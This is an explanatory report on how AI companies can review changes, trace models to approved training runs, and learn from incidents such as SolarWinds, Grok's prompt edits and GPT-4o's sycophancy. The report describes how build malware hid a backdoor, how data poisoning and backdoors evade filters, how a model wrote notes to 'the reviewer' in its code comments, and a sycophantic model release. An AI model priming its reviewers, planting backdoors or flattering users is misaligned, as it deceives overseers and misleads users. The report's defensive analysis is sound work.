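Reviewers rarely see a dangerous change, and rarity itself makes a target easier to miss. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later study of the same problem. The pictures were no harder, but people had learned to expect no target.

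Later experiments have found the effect in searches for weapons in luggage, cancers in mammograms, and road hazards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss rare targets.

People are most likely to miss very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Cancers are similarly rare in breast screening in North America, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate at three or four per 1,000 women screened, or 0.3% to 0.4%.

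Researchers don't agree on why people miss rare targets more often than common ones. One explanation is that people give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, blamed hasty answers, because people who could correct their last response caught many of their own mistakes. But Becker and colleagues report that neither forcing people to wait before answering nor using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the picture they had not looked at removed the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches for rare and common targets among 60 people and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander.

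It is unclear how far these results apply to change review. A luggage screener has only seconds to find a gun but knows what one looks like, whereas an engineer can spend an hour on a change and still may not know what a dangerous one would look like. "Rare" in these experiments also often means one in ten, while a company might see one dangerous change in many thousands. The effect probably runs in the same direction in change review, but the percentages from these experiments should not be used to estimate its size.

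### Double-checking in hospitals

In hospitals, one nurse often prepares a medicine and a second checks it, much as one engineer writes a change and another approves it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies of double-checking. Of the three it rated as good quality, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no difference, and one measured only how often staff double-checked as required. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking prevented harm to patients. The review concluded that the evidence was insufficient, not that double-checking fails.

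For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Observers noted how the nurses checked each dose, and a reviewer who did not know how it had been checked compared the dose with the patient's records to find errors.

The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses did one for more than 93% of them. But only 36 of those checks, or 1% of the doses, were *independent*, meaning that the second nurse worked out the answer without hints. Nearly all the rest were *primed*, meaning that the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result, such as the dose she had calculated. Where double-checking was compulsory, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check than without one, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower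 to 21% higher, so the difference could easily be chance.

When nurses chose to double-check although no rule required it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Perhaps they paid more attention to a check they had asked for, or perhaps more careful nurses ask for more checks. The checks were not randomly assigned, so the study can't show which explanation is right. It also included only 36 independent checks, too few to judge their effect. A double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

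Reviewers are almost always primed by the description of a change. An approver who opens a request headed "Raise tone weight slightly to fix curt answers" reads the edit with that sentence in mind. The engineer who approved the Friday edit in forty seconds may well have read only the heading. The hospital study probably applies better here than the luggage experiments, since the habit it recorded doesn't depend on what people are checking.

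### What code reviewers find

The closest evidence comes from studies of code review. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified the faults that professional and student reviewers had found. Three-quarters of them did not affect the software's visible behavior but made the code harder to maintain, such as confusing names and untidy structure. Catching these faults is useful, but it is not why a company requires a second approver for a safety setting.

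This may be another form of the rare-target effect. Code reviewers find small faults constantly but may look for sabotage for an entire career without finding any, so their attention probably drifts towards the small faults.

Reviewers do poorly even when they know what they are looking for. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application with seven known ones. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers did not reliably do better. These developers were looking specifically for flaws in a program that had several, so an ordinary reviewer with many other requests waiting would presumably find fewer.

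Errors in infrastructure changes can be even harder to catch. The "2.0" in the Friday edit looks wrong only to a reviewer who knows the engineer meant 0.3.

### Five hundred false alarms

Companies often try to help reviewers by flagging suspicious changes. Suppose that one change in 10,000 is bad, and that the screening catches 70% of bad changes and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Out of 10,000 changes, it would flag an average of 0.7 bad ones and about 500 good ones.

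Somebody then has to investigate each alarm. At 20 minutes each, 500 alarms take 167 hours, or about a month of one person's time, and that person will usually find one bad change or none. The chance that any given alarm is real is 0.7 in roughly 501, or 0.14%.

That is about as rare as the rarest items in the luggage game, and players spotted 27% of those. If the person checking the alarms did no better, the company would catch only 27% of the 70% of bad changes that the screening had flagged, or 19% of all its bad changes. The game is a loose guide to this kind of work, but the calculation shows how a company can flag most of its bad changes in screening and still miss most of them in the review that follows.

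People who see hundreds of false alarms learn to dismiss them, which is known as *alert fatigue*. This is reasonable, since someone who dismissed all 500 without looking would nearly always be right, and telling people to take alerts more seriously does not change the 0.14%. Knight Capital's staff left 97 emails unread, Cloudflare left noisy certificate alerts switched off, and Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some flagged training environments as false alarms.

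Fewer false alarms would make the screen more useful. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of good changes instead of 5%, there would be about ten false alarms for the same 0.7 catches, and one alarm in 15 would be real. Such a screen might be worth having even if it caught only half of the bad changes, because people would investigate what it flagged.

### When AI writes the code and AI reads it

Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A reviewer must usually approve a change before it is merged.

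More code means less time for each review unless a company also finds more reviewers. If ten engineers each spend an hour a day on reviews and their team produces 50 changes a day, each change gets 12 minutes. If AI agents help the team produce 200 changes a day, each gets three minutes. The approver may also be the first person to read a change that an agent wrote, whereas an engineer who writes a change by hand has at least read it before the approver does.

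Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats human review as one factor in how likely serious harm is from hidden code flaws and similar sabotage. The company would consider such harm very unlikely if models could not reliably complete complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work, but highly plausible if models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight. In February it judged the actual risk from sabotage to be "very low but not negligible". That judgement gets harder to defend as the amount of code per reviewer grows.

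One answer is to have an AI model read each change before it merges, as Anthropic does for its infrastructure code. People who have seen too many harmless items tend to lose focus and quit early, whereas a model that starts afresh on each change reads the ten-thousandth as thoroughly as the first. It can also read all of a change that a tired engineer would skim. A company can measure how well the model catches faults by running it overnight on thousands of changes with known faults, a test few engineers would put up with.

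The argument against model review is that the reviewing model may miss the same faults as the model that wrote the code, if both learned from much the same data. The formula for two reviewers applies here, with the author as the first reviewer. With a correlation of 0.5, a reviewing model that misses 10% of faults overall misses 55% of the faults the author missed, which are the ones left in the code.

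In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much the errors of more than 350 language models overlap. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so using a reviewer model from another company helps less than one might hope. The questions were mostly exam-style and the models are now old, so 60% is not a reliable estimate of the overlap in code review today, but the result is a reason not to assume that models' errors are independent.

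An AI author can also prime its reviewer. Anthropic found that the model in the training run it rolled back in February 2026 was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. A comment that reads "this has been tested and is safe" could influence a reviewing model much as a nurse who announces the dose influences the colleague checking it. The reviewing software can remove comments before the reviewing model reads the code, but this also removes honest explanations.

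On balance, a company should use AI review, because it is cheap and its weaknesses differ at least partly from those of a tired person. But it should not count as the second person in a two-person rule. An engineer who sees that the AI has approved a change may rely on that approval, as people at Minot relied on their colleagues' checks. It would be safer to hide the AI's verdict until the engineer has recorded a decision.

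### Planted errors

The best-tested remedy for the rare-target effect is to plant more targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier experiments by Wolfe's group, which tested changes such as slowing people's responses and having two people search together. The only change that helped people find more rare targets was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and telling people after each trial whether they were right. This also produced more false alarms.

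Becker and colleagues tried scattering the planted targets through the task instead. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. In one part of the experiment, they added extra displays and gave feedback after each. They either scattered these through the task, with a T in every one, or showed them in a burst, with a T in half. Students found more of the ordinary targets in that part, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The two methods worked about equally well.

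In their later experiments, students looked for two letters, and planting mostly one of them mainly improved detection of that letter. The benefit seems to come more from expecting a particular target than from the feedback. A company that plants only mistyped numbers should therefore expect its reviewers to improve mainly at spotting mistyped numbers. To improve detection of disabled classifiers, loosened permissions and altered scoring code, it would have to plant those too.

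Many countries already require airports to do something similar, using a system called Threat Image Projection. It inserts pictures of guns and explosives into the X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners at once when they spot one. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls too low have to retrain. The system's main purpose has been to train and monitor staff, but Becker and colleagues suggest that it may also directly improve their detection of real threats.

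For change review, a company could plant 100 harmful changes among 10,000 real ones, which would raise the share of bad changes from 0.01% to about 1%. If reviewers caught 70, the company would know its detection rate for such changes was about 70%, give or take nine percentage points. If one in 10,000 real changes is bad, the company would have to wait for a million real changes to learn as much without planting any. The deployment program must store the hash of every planted change and block that change even if a reviewer approves it. Few people should know which changes are planted.

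An auditor can ask for the test results, which are far more informative than a list of approvals. She should also ask what happened to the people who did badly. Minot had run a test of this kind two months before the flight, and the sergeant whose crew failed it was back at work on live missiles.

### Checks that don't start with the answer

A second reviewer helps most when they reach a conclusion independently. For the reward weight change, the system could show the approver the old value and the complaint about curt answers, then ask what the new value should be before revealing the author's. An approver who types 0.3 and then sees 2.0 would notice the discrepancy without being especially alert. The hospital evidence shows that checks probably achieve little when the checker has already seen the first person's answer, but it included too few independent checks to prove that they work better.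 The case for this remedy therefore rests partly on the statistical argument that reviewers whose errors are less correlated are less likely to miss the same mistake.

Independent checking is also too slow for a company to require on every change, and staff at the hospital fell back on primed checks almost every time. A company could reserve independent checks for high-consequence changes and make them impossible to skip, because software can enforce the order of steps in a way that a hospital policy can't.

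Giving reviewers a narrower question also helps. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues had 150 people review code that contained a security flaw. By their estimate, telling reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find it. Adding a detailed checklist made no significant difference. So someone approving a change to a safety setting should have a specific question to answer, such as whether the change could let through something that the classifier currently blocks.

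The luggage research suggests asking reviewers a different question. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that looked most like the target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. The rare-target effect disappeared, but it returned when another team added a second step asking people whether the item they had picked really was a target. Code reviewers could still be required to name the riskiest line in every change, which would at least make it harder to approve a change without reading it.

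The Defense Science Board recommended that crews resume comparing serial numbers and signing a form at every handover, which forces somebody to look at the object. It also recommended that nuclear and non-nuclear missiles never be stored together. An AI company can likewise keep test settings and live settings in separate systems with separate permissions, so that nobody has to notice which one they are editing.

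### Fewer alerts, in order of danger

*Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals whose software warned doctors about dangerous combinations of medicines. Doctors accepted 29% of warnings at the hospital that ranked them by severity and 10% at the hospital that showed them all in the same way.

Doctors at the first hospital complied with 100% of the most severe warnings, but this does not reflect their attention, because the software did not let them go ahead with those combinations. At the other hospital, where the same severe warnings were mixed in with many trivial ones, doctors complied with 34%. The comparison covers only two hospitals, which may have differed in other ways.

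An AI company can sort its alerts similarly. A change that turns off a safety classifier or edits the list of approvers should be held automatically until a second person has dealt with it. Changes that are merely unusual can go into a short daily list, with the most dangerous first, and the rest can be logged without alerting anyone. The company then has to check its ranking by planting some of its test errors among the changes that raised no alert.

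## How can a running model be traced to an approved training run?

Even a thorough code review checks only the source code, which another program then builds into the software that customers run. In 2020 intruders attacked this build step at SolarWinds, whose Orion software helped government agencies and businesses manage their networks.

### SolarWinds, 2020

GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) dates the break-in to as early as January 2019 and reports that the US government attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. In October 2019, SolarWinds unknowingly shipped an Orion update that contained the intruders' test code (Krebs on Security, 2021). By February 2020, the intruders had put malware called Sunspot on a *build server*, a machine that compiles source code into a finished program.

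CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* reports that the malware checked once a second whether the server was building Orion. If so, Sunspot replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, waited for the build to finish and put the original back. A failed build would have brought developers to investigate, so Sunspot first compared the original file's hash with the one it expected, probably to make sure the replacement would fit. The replacement also switched off compiler warnings around the added lines.

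A developer who opened the file before or after a build would have seen the reviewed version. SolarWinds then signed the compromised program and sent it to customers. GAO reports that the compromised updates were available from late March to early June 2020 and that nearly 18,000 customers could have received one. SolarWinds estimated that the intruders later compromised fewer than 100 of those customers, but a government official counted nine federal agencies among the victims. A security firm found the first evidence in November.

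Nothing tied the approved source code for Orion to the program SolarWinds shipped. Customers would still have received the backdoor even if two people had approved every line of the source and a log with honest witnesses had preserved their approvals.

### Signed build records

in-toto, an open-source framework, creates that tie by recording each step between source and product. The project's owner writes a *layout*, which lists the steps, the keys of the people or machines allowed to carry out each one, and how the files from one step feed into the next. Whoever carries out a step signs a *link*, which lists the hashes of the files that went in and the files that came out. A customer can then check that the file the reviewer signed is the file the build server used, and that the program the server produced is the one that arrived.

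The record can be wrong or incomplete, depending on when the recording tool hashes files and which files it has been told to include. If in-toto had hashed Orion's source just before the build began, it would have recorded the clean file, because Sunspot swapped the file moments later. in-toto's *Getting started* guide also warns that the tool leaves out any file a step uses unless someone has told it to include that file. An undeclared input is therefore missing from the record and can't show up as a mismatch.

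SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for grading how far customers can trust such records. Its *Build* track starts at level L0, which has no requirements.

| Level | What it requires | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A record of how the package was built | Honest mistakes; the record is easy to forge |
| L2 | A hosted build platform that creates and signs the record itself | Changes after the build |
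| L3 | A hardened platform that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from their steps | Tampering during the build |

SLSA's *Supply chain threats* claims that the framework could have prevented many well-known attacks. Whether it could have prevented the SolarWinds attack depends on the level. At L2, a compromised build server would have signed an accurate-looking record of the backdoored program. L3 addresses this kind of attack, though customers still have to trust whoever runs the build platform. SolarWinds later wrote that it met many requirements of the top level in an older, four-level version of SLSA, but that it had gaps and its products varied.

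A *reproducible build* reduces the need for trust. The developer sets up the build so that the same source code and tools always produce a bit-for-bit identical file. Someone else then compiles the source on a separate machine and compares hashes. If a second company had been able to do this with Orion, its clean copy would not have matched the one SolarWinds shipped, and the intruders would have had to break into both companies to hide the backdoor.

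### The same chain for a model

An AI company can build a similar chain from its data to the model that answers the public.

| Stage | What the company records | What a mismatch can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Hashes of the dataset, filters, code, settings and base model | Someone changed an input after its approval |
| During training | The settings and files that the job actually read | Someone typed a different reward weight into the start command |
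| End of training | The checkpoint's hash, signed together with the hashes of the inputs | The file came from another run |
| Approval | The checkpoint's hash and its test results | Staff tested a different model |
| Serving | The hash of the weights on each machine | Someone swapped the model |

Banerjee and Aarne propose the last check, in which the company periodically compares the hash of the weights it is serving with the approved hash. With the whole chain in place, an investigator can work backwards from a complaint. Suppose a user complains that a chatbot flatters her. If the company logs which version answered each request, the investigator can use the log entry to find that version's hash, and use the hash to find the approval and the training record, which lists a tone weight of 2.0.

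The company has to make these records during the training run. A software company that loses a build log can usually run the build again, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can regenerate the history of a training run, so the original record is the only authoritative account.

The comparison in the last row is difficult because companies often serve a compressed copy of the model. A common method, *quantization*, stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. The compressed copy has a different hash from the approved checkpoint, although people may use the same name for both. One solution is to keep a signed record of the conversion. A conversion program typically produces the same output from the same input, so an auditor can repeat the conversion and compare hashes even though she can't repeat the training. But compression can measurably reduce accuracy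 on some tasks, so it is better to test and approve the compressed file itself.

A model can also have several parent models. A company may train a small model to imitate a larger one, or average the weights of two models to make a third. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto can't properly represent these relationships, particularly when the parent models come from different organisations.

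### Signatures and lists of ingredients

A large model may be stored in hundreds of files. *Model signing* covers them all with one signature. A program hashes every file, writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the list. If someone later replaces any file, even the small one that defines how text is split into tokens, signature verification fails. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a tool for this in April 2025.

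A signature identifies who published a file, but a malicious file can have a valid signature, as SolarWinds' customers learned. In February 2024 researchers found about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that could run malicious code on any computer that loaded them. The uploaders could have signed those models too, though the signatures would at least have tied each file to an account.

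An *AI bill of materials* goes further and lists a model's ingredients, including its datasets, base model, software and settings. It resembles the "model cards" that many developers already publish, but developers write those by hand and nobody has to check them. A useful bill of materials contains hashes and signatures, so a reader can check whether a dataset is the one listed.

Such lists would be most useful when someone discovers a problem in training data. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion image samples. Image generators had trained on the collection, but nobody could list them all. If every developer had published a bill of materials, investigators could have found the affected models by searching those lists. However, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026)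 note in *AIBoMGen* that few organisations use them, and that in one survey only about half the respondents were familiar with software bills of materials. There are also two competing formats, CycloneDX and SPDX.

### Asking the hardware

A company's server can report the hash of the weights it is running, but an auditor has to decide whether to trust that report. An intruder who has replaced the model can also replace the reporting program.

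*Hardware attestation* gives that job to a separate chip. Most servers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), which can sign statements with a key that never leaves it. When the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM combines each new hash with the value it already holds, like the hash chain in a log, so later software can add to the record but can't rewrite it. The serving program can add the hash of the weights as it loads them. To check the server, the auditor sends the TPM a random number, and the TPM signs that number together with its record. Because the number is new each time, the server can't reuse an old answer.

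The auditor still has to trust the chip's maker, and the record covers what the server loaded, not everything that has happened in its memory since. Vandendriessche and colleagues also point out that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from *trusted execution environments*, the sealed areas that some processors provide for sensitive programs. Attesting one server gives no evidence about the others, so a company with 1,000 servers could show an auditor only the 990 that run the approved model and leave out the other 10.

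### Apple's public log of releases

Apple dealt with the problem of the unseen servers by having customers' devices check them. Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple promised to publish a measurement, in effect a hash, of all the code running on these servers in an append-only transparency log. Before a phone sends a request, it asks the server for an attestation and looks for that measurement in the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers running listed software can read it, even if servers running unlisted software exist.

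Apple also promised to publish the software images that the measurements refer to, so that researchers could inspect them. Without the images, nobody outside Apple could judge whether the listed software was safe.

Apple's system is meant to protect privacy by letting outsiders check the company's promise that its servers don't keep users' data. It doesn't show what data Apple's models learned from or whether anyone reviewed their training. Users also have to trust Apple's hardware, since Apple designs both the servers and the phones that check them. Controlling both made the system easier to build than it would be for a company that rents computers and answers requests from any web browser.

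But even a simpler version would help businesses that rent models. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers had no public list of changes and could not select the earlier version. They could have used a public log of release hashes, with attestation from the servers, to see that the model had changed and on what day, though they would still have had to find out the effects themselves.

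### Why training is hard to repeat

A second party could catch a tampered build of Orion by compiling it again and comparing the two builds. Retraining a model to check it the same way usually produces a mismatch even when nobody has tampered with anything.

Part of the reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can change its result. In the common 32-bit format, which keeps about seven digits, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the 1 is too small to register. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. Training adds up billions of numbers on thousands of chips, and the order depends partly on which chip finishes first. Each difference is tiny but affects the next step, so over many thousands of steps the weights of two untampered runs of the same training process drift apart. Changes to the drivers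 and other software beneath the training code can have the same effect.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor. The cluster signs the usual records, and every signature is valid. If an auditor repeats the run on clean machines, she gets a different hash, but that would happen even without an attack, so the mismatch isn't evidence of one. Build records therefore move the auditor's trust from the model to the system that signs the records.

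*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to make different types of Nvidia chip produce identical training results. The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs, rounds the results, and gives the auditor a record of how borderline values were rounded so that the auditor's chips round them the same way. This worked for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a language model with thousands of times fewer parameters than today's largest. Cesarano and Monperrus's description of training as "inherently non-reproducible" is therefore a little too strong, though nobody has shown that the method would be affordable for a frontier model.

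### Two hundred petabytes, or three megabytes

Weights also change at every training step, so until training ends there is no approved hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping a snapshot of each step, possibly with the training data used, the random seeds and other details, but they expect storage to be a serious problem.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If training takes 100,000 steps, saving the weights after each one would require 200,000 terabytes. Saving a 32-byte hash of the weights at each step instead would require 3.2 megabytes in total. Calculating the hashes takes longer than storing them because each one requires reading all 2 terabytes. If 1,000 machines share the work and each reads 2 gigabytes per second, each hash adds one second to training, which comes to about 28 hours over the whole run.

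On their own, these hashes prove very little. A hash of a real checkpoint looks like 32 random bytes, so a company could fill its log with 100,000 invented values and nobody could tell. Even a genuine hash only identifies a file. It doesn't show which data or code produced the file, or whether the model is safe. A hash becomes evidence when the company has to produce the matching checkpoint and somebody tests it.

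A company can make such tests possible by saving every thousandth checkpoint in full and hashing the rest. The saved weights take up a manageable 200 terabytes. Restarting from a checkpoint also requires the optimizer's working data, which can be several times larger. An auditor can choose a saved checkpoint, repeat the next 1,000 steps using the recorded data and settings, and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint. Each test takes about 1% of the computation used in the original run.

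If someone interfered with half of the 100 segments, an auditor who repeated five at random would have a 97% chance of including at least one affected segment. If they interfered with only one, her chance would be 5%. She also has to allow for rounding differences, and an attacker who adds a few poisoned documents might change the weights by less than the margin she allows. The practical argument for making training exactly repeatable is that any difference would then be suspicious.

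### What researchers have built

AIBoMGen, an open-source prototype from Ghent University, generates a bill of materials every time it trains a model. A user uploads a dataset, a model and settings. The platform runs the training in a closed environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, and then signs an in-toto link and the bill of materials. Users can't run their own code, because it could interfere with the record.

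Vandendriessche and colleagues timed the creation of the record on a computer with one consumer graphics card. It took about 0.4 seconds regardless of how long the training lasted, which added 3% to a 13-second run and less than 0.2% to a run of nearly four minutes. They also report that the platform detected unauthorised changes to all the files it had recorded. But they did not test any model close to the size of a commercial language model, whose files would take far longer to hash.

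The ban on users' own code is a bigger obstacle because AI companies constantly write new training code, and AIBoMGen accepts only approved types of training in one software framework, TensorFlow. The design also relies on a neutral party to run the platform, since an AI company that ran it would be signing its own records. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back the platform. The prototype doesn't cover deployment, and it uses a single key for all its signatures, so anyone who stole that key could forge any record.

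*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks a model, dataset or software package before a company uses it. The gate looks for signed claims about where the item came from, scans it for malicious code and rejects file formats that can run code when opened. It then admits the item, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to examine. The paper does not assume that every item will be signed, which is realistic because much of what developers download is not.

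The four-page proposal reports no implementation or results. Tan and colleagues plan to test it against compromised packages, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with backdoors, and to measure delays and false alarms. The number of false alarms will matter most, because reviewers of quarantined items are prone to alert fatigue.

An earlier prototype, AICert, used a TPM to bind the inputs of a training run to the resulting weights. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) says that a verifier could use AICert to confirm that training had introduced no backdoors, but contradicts this by listing poisoned data and models among the problems the project had yet to address. AICert covered only fine-tuning (adapting an existing model with a smaller dataset) on data that was publicly available online, and no third party had audited it.

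### Proving what a model learned from

All these systems monitor training as it happens. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), looked for ways to check a developer's account of training afterwards. The developer hands over the code, a series of checkpoints and the data in the order the model saw it. The verifier can then repeat parts of the run or use a test that needs less computation. The test relies on the fact that a language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, an advantage that then fades. If the developer claims that a batch of documents came just before the fortieth checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict those documents unusually well.

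This works well for catching a developer who falsely claims to have trained the model on certain data. Proving that the model was trained on nothing else is much harder, because the verifier can only test for documents she has, and a dishonest developer would leave the embarrassing ones off the list. A few hundred extra documents among billions would barely affect the model's results on everything else. The experiments also used models far smaller than commercial ones.

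### A perfect record of poisoned data

A company could do all of this correctly and keep accurate records, yet still train a model on poisoned data. The hashes would still match and the signatures would still be valid if the dataset included planted text, like the text Pliny got into DeepSeek's training data. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in the correct format would pass all of their platform's checks.

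Inspecting the data may not help either. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another experiment, a model learned a backdoor even though neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in its training data.

This is a strong objection to treating a record as proof of safety, particularly for pre-training, where much of the data comes from strangers. It is weaker for the later stages of training, where the data is mostly private and an attacker usually needs access inside the company to tamper with it. Hashes and two-person approval can expose files that such an attacker adds or alters. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this later-stage data less carefully than text from the web, so a company with limited time should start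 its records with it.

Records can also make poisoning harder. Banerjee and Aarne recommend noting the web address and date of every document, logging each filter that altered the data, and recording which model wrote any artificial text. Recording the model matters because it can pass on a hidden trait through seemingly unrelated text if the model trained on that text shares the same base. They also suggest planting known bad samples to check that the filters still catch them, which would reveal whether someone had weakened or replaced a filter. These measures slow people down, and Banerjee and Aarne think companies won't adopt them widely until they become easier to use.

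The record is most valuable once somebody discovers poisoned training data. The company can then look up which checkpoints came before the bad data, which models learned from it and which customers used those models. It needs to keep the data as well as the hashes. With only the hashes, it could confirm that a suspicious document was in the dataset if it had an exact copy, but it could not search for documents that nobody had found yet. After SolarWinds, GAO found that differences in how much data agencies had preserved limited the evidence investigators could collect.

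## How have bad changes reached AI products?

Signed records and second approvers help only if a change goes through them and someone knows what to look for. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how bad changes reached users of products from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the companies.

### Grok's system prompt, February and May 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025 users found a new line in Grok's system prompt. It told the model to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports the explanation given by Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder. An employee had made the edit "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation",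 and xAI reversed it once users pointed it out. Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said the system was working as it should, since the prompts were open for anyone to see.

That view was generous, since outsiders caught the edit after it took effect, and the only safeguard beforehand seems to have been an expectation that staff would ask first.

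At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions ones about a streaming service's name, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Users posted the answers, and the broadcaster CNBC reproduced them.

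xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprints, said the edit broke company policy and that someone had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. The statement gives a start time but no end time, though it describes the incident as something that happened "yesterday". xAI did not name the person or explain how they got around the review, and the remedy depends on that explanation. If the employee could write directly to the live prompt, xAI needed to remove that access. If a colleague approved the edit without reading it, removing the access would not have helped.

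xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

### Did publishing the prompts help?

Outsiders can check only xAI's promise to publish its system prompts, which the company largely kept. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* recorded that xAI regularly released the full prompts for several products, including the bot on X. It found no similar disclosure for frontier systems at Google DeepMind or Meta.

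Publishing a chatbot's prompts lets outsiders follow deliberate changes and dispute specific wording. In July 2025 Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that new instructions directed Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims it could support. He could compare these instructions with the previous update, from two months earlier. The Decoder reports that, in tests by the New York Times, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July. xAI intended those edits, so an audit that checked only whether someone had approved them would probably have found nothing wrong.

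But the published prompts did not include every instruction Grok was given. On the night of 7 July, a change to other code brought back old instructions that xAI had stopped using, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and 16 hours passed before xAI took the bot offline. The company then deleted the old code. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed, about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", had never appeared in the published prompts. He thought xAI's manual updates to the public files were inadequate and wanted the files to update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

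Automatic updating would help only if the program published the complete prompt that the model receives. In July, code outside the main prompt file added the harmful text, so even a careful reviewer of that file could have missed it. The server could record a hash of each complete prompt and raise an alarm if the hash didn't match any approved version.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

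This time the change went through review. OpenAI ran automated tests and safety tests, and experienced staff spent time talking to the model, a step the company calls "vibe checks". It then ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which no launch test measured. OpenAI launched the update because the automated and A/B test results were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

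The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

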